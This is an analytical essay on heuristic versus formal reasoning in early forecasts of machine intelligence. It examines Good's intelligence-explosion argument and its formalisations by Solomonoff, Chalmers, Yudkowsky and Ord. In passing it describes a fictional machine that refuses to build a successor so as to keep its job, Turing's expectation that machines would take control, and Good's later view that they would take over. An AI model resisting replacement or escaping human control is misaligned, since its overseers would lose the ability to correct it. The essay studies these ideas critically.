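# Heuristic and formal reasoning in early forecasts of machine intelligence

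## What heuristic argument is, and how it differs from formal analysis

Heuristic argument makes a conclusion plausible without proving it, and further information can overturn the conclusion. Formal analysis derives a conclusion by stated rules from stated definitions and premises, as in a mathematical proof or a model written out in equations. The best-known early forecasts of machine intelligence are mostly heuristic. Alan Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, predicted that in about fifty years a computer could hold a typed conversation so well that an average questioner, after five minutes, would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of telling it from a person. The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, thought it more probable than not that somebody would build an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far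 surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, before the end of the century. Herbert Simon, an economist who helped to write some of the first AI programs, also made bold forecasts. They worked from definitions, analogies with the brain, rough arithmetic and the early successes of the first programs, without proof that such machines would come or a tested model of how.

### Plausible and demonstrative reasoning

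George Pólya, a mathematician at Stanford, made the same distinction in different terms in the preface to *Induction and Analogy in Mathematics*, dated May 1953. He called the reasoning of a proof "demonstrative" and the reasoning that supports a conjecture "plausible". A proof settles the matter for good, while plausible reasoning stays "hazardous, controversial, and provisional". His examples of plausible reasoning included the physicist's inductive evidence, the lawyer's circumstantial evidence and the economist's statistics.

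Pólya considered plausible reasoning necessary even in mathematics, because mathematicians have to guess a theorem before they prove it and guess the idea of the proof before they work through the details. He also held that demonstrative reasoning, the kind used in proofs, cannot by itself yield essentially new knowledge about the world. Any claim about what engineers will have built by the year 2000 therefore includes a guess. Someone who builds a formal model has to write the guess down as a premise, where a critic can find it. In a heuristic argument, the guess can remain a hidden premise, an unstated assumption without which the conclusion does not follow.

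There is no agreed way to score plausible reasoning. Logicians have codified the rules of proof, while the standards for plausible argument are, in Pólya's word, "fluid". Two competent people can disagree about how strongly a forecast's argument supports its conclusion without either making a logical error.

In a common pattern of plausible inference, a conjecture implies another statement, that statement looks true, and so the conjecture becomes more credible. This is a fallacy as a deduction, since false premises can have true consequences, but it is respectable as evidence, and great mathematicians have relied on it. Barry Mazur, in *Is it plausible* (2023), retells a case that Pólya had used. The eighteenth-century mathematician Leonhard Euler was interested in a conjecture because it would let him prove that every whole number is a sum of three triangular numbers (numbers of the form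 x(x + 1)/2). Euler believed the result about triangular numbers, but nobody had yet published a proof of it. He was supporting one unproved belief with another, and Mazur finds this reasoning strange.

### An estimate that is precise, well supported and unproved

Twin primes are pairs of prime numbers that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Pólya (1959), in *Heuristic Reasoning in the Theory of Numbers*, showed how to estimate their frequency without proving anything about them.

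Pólya began with the prime number theorem, a proved result that gives a large number x a chance of about 1/log x of being prime, where log is the natural logarithm. Near thirty million, that is roughly one number in seventeen. For x and x + 2 both to be prime, no smaller prime may divide either of them. For half of all numbers x, neither x nor x + 2 is divisible by 2. For an odd prime p, exactly one of any p consecutive values of x makes x divisible by p, and a different one makes x + 2 divisible by p. That leaves p − 2 values for which neither is divisible by p, a chance of (p − 2)/p. He then multiplied these chances together, as if divisibility by one prime had no bearing on divisibility by another.

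That last step is a guess, and Pólya showed that it goes wrong by trying the same method on single primes, where the correct answer is known to be 1/log x. Any number with no prime factor up to its square root is prime, so the multiplication ought to stop at √x. But stopping there gives about 1.12/log x, which is too large, and continuing to x gives about 0.56/log x, which is too small. So he chose a stopping point in between, x raised to the power 0.561, only because it gives the correct answer. He then used the same stopping point for pairs, without claiming to understand why it should work.

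This heuristic argument gives a chance of about 1.32/(log x)² that x and x + 2 are both prime. G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood had reached the same formula decades earlier by a much deeper argument, though that was not a proof either. Adding up these chances for all numbers up to thirty million gives a prediction of about 152,800 pairs of twin primes. D. H. Lehmer and his wife had counted them by machine and found 152,892. The same reasoning applies to primes separated by other distances. Pairs 6 apart, for example, should be twice as common as twins, and the Lehmers' counts gave a ratio of 1.994. For every even distance up to 70, the observed ratio is within half a per cent of the predicted one, and a later paper, *A new look at Pólya's prime gap heuristics*, extends the comparison to distances up to 256.

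The formula implies that there are infinitely many twin primes, but no one has proved this. In 2013 Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within 70 million of each other, and by the next year other mathematicians had lowered that figure to 246. In September 2026 Weijie Su, a statistician at OpenAI and the University of Pennsylvania, used AI to lower it to 186. He told Han Yangmei (2026), in *孪生素数间隙刷新至186！苏炜杰独家解读*, that a proof of the twin prime conjecture was still very distant. Even with a strong unproved assumption, a structural obstacle keeps the current method from getting below 6.

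A heuristic argument can give an answer accurate to within a fraction of a per cent, even when its author knows exactly which step is unsound. Pólya's estimate for twin primes was believable because he could check it against a count of more than 150,000 pairs, and anyone who doubted him could count more.

### Two meanings of "heuristic"

In early AI papers, "heuristic" usually means a rule of thumb inside a program rather than a kind of argument. This usage is linked to Pólya through Allen Newell, who wrote the Logic Theorist, one of the first working AI programs, with Simon and the programmer Cliff Shaw. As a student at Stanford, Newell took every class Pólya taught, according to *In Pursuit of Mind* (Laird and Rosenbloom, 1992). The early papers on the Logic Theorist do not cite Pólya, however.

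The Logic Theorist looked for proofs of theorems in symbolic logic. At each step it could transform the symbols in far more ways than it could try, so it used rules of thumb to choose the promising ones. It produced its first proof in August 1956. The search was heuristic, but the result was a formal proof that anybody could check line by line without knowing how the program had found it. Pólya had described mathematicians as working in much the same way.

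A rule of thumb in a program is also easy to test, because one can run the program. Describing a design for a chess machine in 1955, Newell wrote that its mechanisms were "so complicated that it is impossible to predict whether they will work", and that the point was to build the machine and see. A heuristic argument about machines fifty years off can't be tested this way until the fifty years have passed. The two meanings of "heuristic" are easy to confuse because the people who wrote heuristic programs also made heuristic forecasts. A program's success shows that its rules of thumb suit its task, but it is much weaker evidence for its author's forecast about the year 2000.

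### Why the forecasters had so little to work with

Newell could not forecast the behaviour of a chess program he had designed himself, and Turing and Good were writing about machines that nobody had designed. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, trace the field's uncertainty to the fact that neither the machine nor detailed plans for it exist, which leaves hardly any chance to run the usual cycle of hypothesis, prediction and test.

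Turing recognized that someone might ask why not test existing computers with questioners and collect statistics. He answered that he was asking about "imaginable computers", regardless of what existing ones could do. The machine then working at Manchester stored about 165,000 binary digits, while his forecast assumed about a billion, some six thousand times as many.

Early forecasters had no agreed definition of machine intelligence. Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a conversation test that a machine could pass or fail. Good defined his ultraintelligent machine only by what it would outdo, and he offered no blueprint. He named as one of the main difficulties in his subject how to estimate "the probabilities of events that have never occurred". He was writing about machine memory, but his forecast faced the same difficulty.

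### How Turing and Good defended speculation

Turing defended the use of conjecture right after making his prediction. He wrote that conjecture influences scientists, who do not simply move from one established fact to the next. Conjectures suggest useful lines of research, he argued, and "no harm can result" as long as the author makes clear which statements are proved and which are guesses.

Turing mostly follows this rule in his own paper. He argues in some detail that one digital computer, with enough storage and speed and the right program, can mimic any machine that moves between a finite number of distinct states. That part is close to formal analysis. He gives the figures of fifty years and 70 per cent afterwards, and introduces both with "I believe".

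The rule doesn't stop other people from dropping the label when they repeat a claim. Armstrong and his co-authors are careful readers, and their introduction reports Turing's figure as an estimate. But a page or two later, their list of examples gives it as "An AI will pass the Turing test by 2000". This version omits the five minutes, the 30 per cent, and the fact that Turing was stating a belief. The harm he ruled out can come from how others restate his claim, which he could not control.

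Good made no apology for speculating, because work on the ultraintelligent machine had barely begun. He wrote that engineers reach a good design by successive approximation, using speculation, theory and experiment, and that the share of speculation has to be "highest in the early stages of any endeavor". In his summary, he put the word "conclusions" in quotation marks and called them "primarily the opinions of the writer".

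This is a fair defence of speculating, but it does not help readers judge how much to believe. Good thought it "more probable than not" that the machine would arrive within the century, but he wrote that it would then "unquestionably" set off an "intelligence explosion", his name for the rapid rise in ability once machines design better machines. A single disclaimer at the end applies equally to both claims.

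Good also had a more general reason for stopping short of full analysis, and it came from his own work on decisions. On the usual principle of rationality, a person should choose the action with the highest expected utility, meaning the value of each possible outcome weighted by its probability. Good added that one must also allow for the expected cost of handling information, "including theorizing". Thinking takes time and money. It pays to go on only while

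expected improvement in the decision > cost of the further analysis.

Past that point, it is rational to accept a rough answer. Good had made this argument in papers of 1952 and 1962, and in 1965 he used it to explain why a listener retains a word but not its exact sound.

Good's own figures show when the principle justifies a rough estimate. He started from an estimate that the economist J. M. Keynes had been worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world. He suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much, and he doubted that anyone would raise more than a thousandth of Keynes's value to build it. On those numbers, the project is worth funding if its chance of success is better than one in a billion. The decision is the same whether the true chance is 10 or 60 per cent, so it isn't worth spending years to find a more precise figure.

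But Good also wrote, in passing, that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that the machine might do enormous harm. If further thought could show that the machine's value is negative, it could reverse the decision, so by the same arithmetic that thought is extremely valuable. The principle therefore lets a forecaster be rough about how likely the machine is, but not about whether it would be good for anyone. The principle is also hard to apply, because a person has to guess what more analysis would find before doing it.

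### Kinds of forecast and ways of reaching them

Good's two claims about the machine differ in kind as well as in confidence. One is a timeline forecast, which gives a date for some ability. The other is a conditional forecast, which claims only that if one thing happens, another will follow, without saying when. The twentieth century ended without an ultraintelligent machine, which counts only mildly against Good's timeline because he gave it odds only slightly better than even. That outcome doesn't count against his claim about an intelligence explosion, because nobody had built the machine that was supposed to start it.

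Dates are especially hard to predict when the goal requires new ideas. Armstrong and colleagues distinguish "grind", where steady work and resources will achieve the goal, from "insight", where they may not. Their example of insight is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the primes are distributed, and they asked how anyone would predict when it would be solved. The mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's AI model Claude proved it in November 2026. One week earlier, forecasters still expected a proof in 2035, according to the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

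Armstrong and colleagues also list six methods people use to make predictions about AI. They do not sort these methods into formal and heuristic, but most fit fairly clearly into one category or the other.

| Method | What the forecaster does | Formal or heuristic |
|---|---|---|
| Causal model | Works out the end state from known causes and starting facts, as in physics | Formal, once the forecaster has fixed the causes and the facts |
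| Non-causal model | Extends a measured trend without a theory of what drives it | Formal in the calculation, heuristic in assuming that the trend will last |
| Outside view | Groups the case with past cases and expects the same pattern | Heuristic, because everything hangs on which cases belong together |
| Philosophical argument | Reasons from concepts to what AI can or cannot be, or to problems it must overcome | Sometimes deductive in form, usually heuristic in its premises |
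| Expert judgement | Bridges gaps in the argument with a trained feel for the field | Heuristic |
| Non-expert judgement | Bridges the same gaps without the training | Heuristic |

Armstrong and colleagues note that causal models are rarely possible outside the hard sciences, because people seldom understand the causes well enough. The early forecasters did not, so they had to rely on the methods in the lower rows of the table, above all expert judgement. Expert judgement may well have been the best method they had, but it works badly without prompt feedback, and a forecaster who names a date fifty years away gets none. When Armstrong and colleagues compared experts' dates for AI with those of non-experts, they could see no difference between the two.

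In practice people combine the methods, and the part of a forecast that looks most exact is often the part that matters least. Armstrong and colleagues describe an expert who expects AI once computers reach a certain power, and who uses Moore's law, the long-running trend towards more components on each chip, to predict the year. Although the trend has been measured for decades, the predicted year will be wrong if that much power is not enough for AI, and the only support for that assumption is the expert's opinion.

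## The argument from machines that design machines

Good's conditional forecast needs no date or measured trend. Good states it in three sentences, starting with a definition, and the documentary film-maker James Barrat calls it "a simple and elegant proof" in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. One step is close to a proof, but the later step to an intelligence explosion rests on premises that Good never stated.

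### What follows from the definition

Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that far surpasses people at all intellectual activities could design even better machines. Suppose engineers design the first such machine, A. By definition, A designs machines better than any of the engineers can. The best machine they have designed is A, so A's best design, B, ought to be better than A.

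This argument works as long as a "better designer" produces better designs, not just the same designs sooner, and a better design is possible. However, Good's definition compares the machine with "any man", one person at a time, although no one person would have designed A. He expected design work on the machine to begin only after "many people have talked big, and others have built small". A machine can outdo every member of a large team and still fall short of the whole team, unless its lead is very large or its owners can afford many copies.

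The argument has another gap if people trained A or copied it from the brain instead of designing it. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain a vast artificial neural network, which would learn from reward and punishment much as a child does. He had already pointed out in a lecture for IBM, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), that engineers might copy the structure of the brain without understanding it. In either case, A could be a better designer than any person and still be unable to improve on the process that produced it.

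The definition does not support any step after B, because it compares machines only with people. B could be better than A at most things but no better at designing machines, in which case the improvement might stop there.

Two of Good's conclusions don't depend on an intelligence explosion. He wrote that human intelligence "would be left far behind", but by definition this is true as soon as A is switched on. He also called A "the last invention that man need ever make". If A invents better than anyone, people can stop inventing even if A never designs a successor. Because these two conclusions follow so easily, a reader can assume that the explosion follows too.

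### The premises behind "unquestionably"

Good asserted rather than argued that better machines would "unquestionably" lead to an explosion. In the IBM lecture he had used the word "clearly". Good (1962) once defined an "explosive" development, in a note in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, as one "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science". That is a claim about the pace of science, which historians could at least try to check. By 1965 he was writing about an explosion of intelligence, and he gave no unit or rate for it.

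Machines could keep designing better machines forever without causing an intelligence explosion. Suppose machine B beats machine A by ten points on some scale, the next machine beats B by five, and each later gain is half the one before. The machines never stop improving, but they never get more than twenty points ahead of A. Later writers have put such cases into equations, but the conditions that Good's conclusion requires can be listed without them.

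| Hidden premise | What would support it | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Much better machines than the first are possible | Physical limits that lie far above the first machine's performance | A limit on useful size or complexity only a little above it |
| Each machine is a better designer than the last, by enough | Measured gains that hold steady or grow over several generations | Gains that dwindle because designers find the easy improvements first |
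| Each generation takes little time | Delays that come mostly from slow human thinking | Experiments, training or construction that take just as long however clever the designer is |
| Materials, equipment and money do not run short | Improvements that need only new programs, or better machines that cost less | A cost that multiplies with each generation |
| Somebody sets the machine to work on its successor, and it does the work | Owners who profit from every improvement | Owners who stop, or a machine that will not cooperate |

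Good discussed several of these points, though mostly outside the famous paragraph. In 1962 he wondered whether a brain above a certain size might be impossible to organize and become "mentally unbalanced", just as firms and countries can grow too large. This would explain why genius goes with madness and why people in general are not much cleverer. He preferred other explanations, namely that people often mistreat geniuses in their youth and that a larger head would make the human body top-heavy. Those are good reasons not to treat the size of the human brain as a universal limit, but they don't show that machines have no limit of their own. He also passed on a warning from a colleague, R. A. Fairthorne, that experiments on small artificial networks may be very misleading about large ones. If so, nobody could have used the machines of 1962 to settle whether such a limit exists.

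The need for experiments is a problem for the premise about speed. Good himself held that engineers need experiment as well as theory, which implies that some of the work cannot go faster just because the designer thinks faster. He expected the experiments needed to test his theory of the brain to be "laborious and expensive". A fellow editor added an objection in brackets at the end of the 1962 article, that some scientific problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time over them. The editor's example, psychical research, is a poor one, but the objection holds in any field where researchers are short of evidence rather than ideas.

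Good dealt with cost only briefly. In the 1962 article, people ask the machine to design "a far more economical and larger machine", and it presumably does. This assumes that the machine can produce such a design, which a sceptic would question. In 1965 he discussed a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. He answered that the machine could improve itself gradually "by acquiring new equipment". This avoids the problem of the machine's reluctance, but somebody still has to make the equipment and pay for it.

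### Bowden's objection and "double the cost"

The explosion starts from an ultraintelligent machine, so Good also needed a way to get to one from a machine of ordinary human ability. He offered it in reply to B. V. Bowden, a computer pioneer who had said on British television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, because it was easier to make human brains "by the usual method". Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be uneconomical, but he thought it "fairly probable" that if engineers could build one, they could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money.

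Good gave no calculation for the factor of two. The nearest thing to one is an argument from evolution in his 1962 article. A baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, but only about a million of those were in human form. He concluded that the main difficulty is to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Going from the lizard to the baby would multiply the cost many times, but going from an ordinary baby to "the baby Newton and better" would add only a small percentage.

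This is a reasonable argument that genius needs little extra hardware, but a much weaker one that extra hardware produces genius. If Newton's brain contained about as much material as anyone else's, its arrangement made him exceptional, and doubling the number of components in a machine does not by itself improve their arrangement. Some of Good's own facts support this reading. He mentioned in 1959 that chimpanzees have almost as many neurons in the cortex as people do. In 1965 he cited an estimate that whales have about three times as many neurons as people, and joked that some whales might be ultraintelligent. An ultraintelligent machine also has to be far better than any human being, including Newton.

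The size of the factor matters because Bowden was asking whether a human-level machine would be worth its price. If ultraintelligence costs only twice as much, builders can skip the human-level machine, and nobody has to justify it. If it costs a thousand times as much, they may have only a machine that does what people already do, at greater expense, for years. Good said that Bowden had overlooked the intelligence explosion. But Bowden was discussing a machine of human ability, while Good's explosion starts from a far better one, and only the guess about cost connects the two.

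### How little the argument changed

Good found it curious that people so seldom made his point outside science fiction. An early example is John W. Campbell's 1935 story "The Machine", in which a machine given the task of making a better machine advances more and more rapidly as it improves itself. Good first hinted at the point himself when he reviewed a book by D. R. Hartree on calculating machines in *Reviews of Statistical and Economic Books*. Good (1951) suggested that a machine would probably cross the line from man's inferior to his superior if it "could do its own programming".

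In a lecture the same year, Turing said that once machine thinking had started, it would probably "not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage. His reasons were that the machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. Unlike Good, he did not mention machines designing their successors.

Good had the whole argument by December 1958, when he gave the IBM lecture. Once a machine was "good enough", people would have it design a better one, and an explosion would follow. The 1965 definition is stricter, requiring the machine to beat people at everything. This makes the first step of the argument more secure, because it guarantees that the machine can design. But a machine that was brilliant at design and terrible at poetry could start the process just as well, so the definition also makes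 the explosion seem further off than it needs to be.

In the lecture, Good gave another reason to expect a sudden change, which he left out of the 1965 paper. He thought that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was near a "critical size", so there would be only a short period between having no very good machine and having a great many excellent ones. By 1962 he was writing that machines with only "a modicum of intelligence" could be fantastically useful for finding information. The two claims seem to conflict, unless the critical size applies only to machines built like brains.

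Earlier in the lecture, Good had sketched some of the theory that the argument lacks, but he did not use it when he discussed the intelligence explosion a few pages later. He defined learning as changing a procedure in response to experience, in a way that tends to improve it. "Learning of type II" changes the method of making those changes, and each higher type changes the method used by the type below it. He saw that a machine would have to recognize when it had improved its own way of classifying things. Programmers could arrange this when the task was to separate points into clusters, but he admitted that it was not easy in general.

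Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, came closer to doing so in September 1966, in a passage reprinted in Scientific American's *A Veiled Warning on Artificial Intelligence from 1966*. He wrote that a program needs at least a rudimentary understanding of how it solves problems, and some ability to recognize an improvement, before it can improve itself substantially. He saw no reason why a machine couldn't have both, though the programs of the day could improve only programs much simpler than themselves. This improves on Good's argument because researchers can test a program for these abilities. But Minsky then wrote that a "rapid evolutionary process will begin" once programs have "a genuine capacity for self-improvement". He gave no more reason for expecting the process to be rapid than Good had given for "unquestionably".

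### Docility, survival and extinction

Good ends the paragraph by saying that the machine will be the last invention people need to make only if it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The explosion does not depend on this condition. The condition is close to circular, since people could trust the machine's advice about controlling it only if it was already docile enough to advise them honestly. Good gave no reason to expect the machine to be docile. Barrat notes that people who quote the paragraph usually leave the condition out. Good also left it out when he repeated the claim in his conclusions.

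Barrat notes that they usually leave out the paper's opening sentence as well, in which Good claimed that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. The explosion argument doesn't support this claim. Good needed to show that people are likely to perish without the machine, that nothing else would save them and that the machine would. He wrote only that it would give the human race "a good chance of surviving indefinitely", and in the next sentence he allowed that it might instead make the human race redundant. Barrat connects the claim with the Cold War and with Good's work as a wartime codebreaker, when computing machines helped defeat Germany, which may explain why Good believed it but isn't evidence for it.

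Good later stopped believing this. In 1998 the IEEE Computer Society gave him an award and asked him for a biography. Nobody read it aloud at the ceremony, and Barrat obtained a copy years later from Good's former assistant, Leslie Pendleton. In it Good wrote, in the third person, that he now suspected the word "survival" in his opening sentence should be "extinction". He thought that international competition made it impossible for people to prevent the machines from taking over, and that "we are lemmings".

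Good had changed his mind about control. Pendleton remembered the change as being about the intelligence explosion, but Good does not retract that prediction in the words that Barrat quotes. In 1962 he had imagined an American and a Russian machine meeting at a summit conference, where they would presumably decide to join into a single machine. By 1998, he expected the worst because of rivalry between countries.

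Good had already recognized the danger in 1959, when he wrote that the explosion might lead to "a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled it. In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) proposed an association to deal with the dangers. In the 1998 note he at least named a cause, competition. A proper argument would also have had to show why countries could not agree to hold back, but he was writing only a few lines of autobiography.

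### What supports the date

Good put his dated forecast and his conditional forecast in one sentence of his conclusions. Read strictly, his "more probable than not" applies to both together, so he must have thought the machine's arrival by 2000 was at least that likely.

The 1965 paper contains little that bears on when an ultraintelligent machine would be built. Good expected that by about 1980 people working very closely with computers would achieve enough to attract large grants, and that large computers would "surely" reach a billion pulses per second. That leaves twenty years to build the machine with that money and hardware. He did not estimate how long the design would take, but he did give reasons for delay. He doubted that anyone would provide enough money "without first building the machine", and he thought its designers would need to understand more about the brain, or about thought,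 than anyone yet did.

His earlier forecasts gave sooner dates. In the IBM lecture he guessed that "a really useful artificial brain" would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which put it between about 1972 and 1988. That guess assumed people would manage it within a century, which he thought more likely than not. In 1962 he offered 1978, "for what it is worth", in a book he had edited himself, subtitled "An Anthology of Partly-Baked Ideas" (Banks, 1996, *A Conversation with I. J. Good*). In 1965 he moved the date to the end of the century, and in 1970 to "within a few decades".

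Good may have become less optimistic about hardware. IEEE Computer Society's *Irving John (Jack) Good* quotes his 1962 prediction that computers would reach ten billion pulses per second by 1978, ten times the speed he assumed for 1980 in the later paper. But he never linked the change in speed to the change in date. Although he was an expert on probability, he gave no reason why the odds should pass one half by 2000 rather than by 1980 or 2050.

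## Putting the self-improvement argument into equations

Good never said how much each machine would improve on the last, or how long each improvement would take. Anyone who writes his argument as an equation has to specify both, and Ray Solomonoff, an American researcher who worked on machine learning, was one of the first to do so. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) modeled what might happen once machines joined the people improving computers.

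### Solomonoff's equations

Let c be the size of the computer science community, counting machines as well as people, and let x be the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is the rate of spending on AI computers. At R = 1 and starting prices, one year's spending buys machines equal to the whole human community. Then

dc/dt = R·x

d(ln x)/dt = A·c

The equation for c simply calculates the number of new machine researchers by multiplying spending by what a dollar buys. The equation for x contains the substantive assumption, that the speed of progress in computing is proportional to the number of researchers. Solomonoff assumed that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every four years with human researchers alone, which sets A at about 0.173. Once machines have doubled the size of the research community, that doubling time falls to two years.

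Combining the two equations gives

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

Because c is squared, it reaches infinity at a finite date for any positive R. This takes about 4.5 years at R = 1, 11 years at R = 0.1 and 21.5 years at R = 0.01. Cutting the budget to a hundredth makes the wait less than five times as long, so the date depends only weakly on the budget.

Solomonoff also estimated when c would reach infinity. He guessed that hardware as powerful as a human brain cost $10 million in 1985, so ten thousand such machines would have cost $100 billion. After forty years of falling prices, they would cost $100 million. Spending $10 million a year from then on corresponds to R = 0.1, and c would reach infinity about 11 years later, around 2036. He wrote that infinities like this usually mean the equations have stopped being valid, and he expected only that the community would grow to at least 100 times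 its original size.

The equations apply only once somebody knows how to program a machine to do computer science. Solomonoff thought this required a general theory of problem solving, so his projected dates depend on someone developing that theory in time. He had no equation for how long this would take, but wrote "I feel" that it could be anywhere from 1 to 50 years, most likely 2 to 25.

Evidence from the chip industry also counts against making progress proportional to the number of researchers. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) cites a 2020 review of Moore's law by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of the industry's research fell eighteenfold, and it kept improving chips at a steady pace by using far more labour and capital. If progress were proportional to research effort, the extra effort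 should have made chips improve much faster.

Solomonoff later reconsidered his numbers but not this assumption. In an afterword, he wrote that brain-sized hardware might cost 3 to 10 times more than he had guessed. But he also thought he had overestimated the size of machine needed to match the community by at least as large a factor, because the parts of one large machine can share all their information, while human scientists have to talk to each other. He noted that the two corrections partly cancel, though he had no measurements for either.

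### Chalmers's numbered premises

Solomonoff's researchers become more numerous and faster, but no cleverer. David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguished a "speed explosion", for which he credited Solomonoff, from Good's intelligence explosion, and pointed out that either could happen without the other. Chalmers, a philosopher, then rewrote Good's argument as a list of premises. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far above the cleverest human as that human is above a mouse. With his time limits filled in, the argument is roughly this:

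1. Within centuries, there will be AI.
2. Within decades of AI, there will be AI+.
3. Within decades of AI+, there will be AI++.
4. So, within centuries, there will be AI++.

Each line has the proviso "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using their ability to build intelligent systems, such as a war, a ban, a shortage of resources or a lack of interest.

Chalmers gave two arguments for the premise about AI: that the brain is a machine which engineers will eventually be able to copy, and that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight. His step to AI+ works only if people build AI by an "extendible" method, one that they can easily improve. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but it isn't obviously an extendible method, and neither is copying a brain neuron by neuron. Good's argument has a gap at this point, which Chalmers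 filled by arguing that copied brains would help people find an extendible method.

The step from AI+ to AI++ is Good's explosion. It depends on what Chalmers called the "proportionality thesis", that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than its designer, 49 generations are enough for a hundredfold increase. If the gains halve each time, the total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent. Good wrote "unquestionably" at the step in his argument that depends on this thesis. Chalmers regarded diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious objection to it.

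His evidence for the thesis is thin. He observed that a fairly small gap in design ability separated Turing, who could design a computer, from an average person, who could design nothing of importance. Thorstad objects that this is one case from the earliest days of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries, so it can't show that returns stay high over many generations. He adds that plenty of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but unable to design a computer.

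Chalmers had partly anticipated the point about intelligence by showing that the argument works for any ability in which gains bring proportionate gains in the power to create systems with more of it. Programming might be such an ability. Readers who distrust the idea of general intelligence can therefore still accept the argument, but they need evidence that such an ability exists and that it correlates with something they care about, such as skill at science.

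The numbered version also shows how much the argument depends on the choice of scale. A score that goes from 10 to 100 to 1,000 multiplies by ten each time, but its logarithm only goes from 1 to 2 to 3. Chalmers admitted that if the argument succeeds on one scale of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on another. He therefore restricted it to scales that match people's intuitions, which leaves an important part of the argument to judgement. The proof is also in terms of generations rather than years, so to get "within decades" he needed a separate premise that later machines will run on much faster hardware.

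Chalmers put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half and gave no figures for the later steps. He thought the most likely obstacles were motivational, meaning that people or machines might choose not to build the next system.

### Yudkowsky's returns on reinvestment

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treated the proportionality thesis as an open problem in economics and asked how much more intelligence an AI gets back when it uses its intelligence to improve itself. He illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi started in Chicago in 1942. In a reactor, k is the average number of new neutrons that result from each neutron. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. Fermi's reactor had a k of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because it depended on a small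 share of neutrons that emerge late. With the same k from prompt neutrons alone, which emerge almost immediately, its output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

Yudkowsky described three scenarios for AI in these terms. With k below 1, each gain takes exponentially more work than the last, and self-improvement peters out. With k slightly above 1, AI speeds up the world economy, perhaps to a doubling time of between a month and a year, but no single machine gets far ahead of the rest. With k far above 1, a single AI improves itself quickly, because it can rewrite its own software without waiting for new factories.

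He then listed historical facts that bear on the choice, and they support different answers. In chess, exponentially more computing power gives only steady gains in rating, but programmers had also found much better methods. IBM's Deep Blue was rated about 2,700 using 11.8 billion operations a second, while the later program Deep Rybka 3 reached 3,202 with 2.4 billion. Intel had to employ more and more researchers to keep chips improving, yet computing power grew faster than the cost of the research. Human brains have about four times the cortex of chimpanzee brains, and people seem to get far more than four times the benefit.

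Yudkowsky warned against picking whichever of these curves looks most like AI and extending it. He wanted a model of the underlying causes that could explain all of them. He had asked the futurist Ray Kurzweil why his chart showed Moore's law continuing at the same pace after computers became a billion times as powerful as a brain. Yudkowsky reasoned that if engineers cause the trend, engineers who work much faster should change it.

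He proposed three steps towards a formal theory. The first is to write each person's position separately as growth curves, with defined inputs and outputs, and to state which curves that person thinks are inconsistent with history. The second is to build a common model, with a table showing which assumptions lead to which outcomes. The last and hardest step is to spread probability over a wide range of possible models, adjust it using the historical evidence, and see what the models that remain plausible predict.

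Yudkowsky expected even a finished theory to give only "mostly qualitative yes-or-no answers" to a few questions, and no arrival date. He already believed the answer to the main question was yes, and said he would be surprised if a model changed his mind. He would also trust a complicated model more if its result could be restated as something like "Smart minds build even smarter minds." This is a sensible protection against mistakes in a large model, but a model that people trust only when it matches the informal argument is not much of a test of that argument.

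### The simplest growth model

The question of returns fits into a single equation with two unknowns. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows how researchers usually get there from an economic model of research that Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A be how efficiently AI software uses computing power, and L the amount of research labour. Jones's model gives

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

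Here δ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much faster research goes with more labour. It is 1 if doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress, and less than 1 if researchers get in each other's way. The exponent β measures how much harder further gains become as researchers use up the easy ideas.

Now suppose that AI does all the research. Labour is then the computing power C multiplied by A, because software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Replacing L with C·A, keeping C fixed and dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate:

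(dA/dt)/A = k·A^(λ−β)

Whenever A doubles, the growth rate is multiplied by 2^(λ−β), so each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The doubling time therefore shrinks if λ is larger than β and grows if λ is smaller.

Suppose that the first doubling takes 12 months and λ is 1.

| | β = 0.7 | β = 1 | β = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First four doublings, in months | 12, 9.7, 7.9, 6.4 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 12, 14.8, 18.2, 22.4 |
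| Tenth doubling | 1.8 months | 12 months | 78 months |
| Time to a roughly thousandfold gain | 56 months | 10 years | 30 years |
| All doublings together | About 64 months | No limit | No limit |

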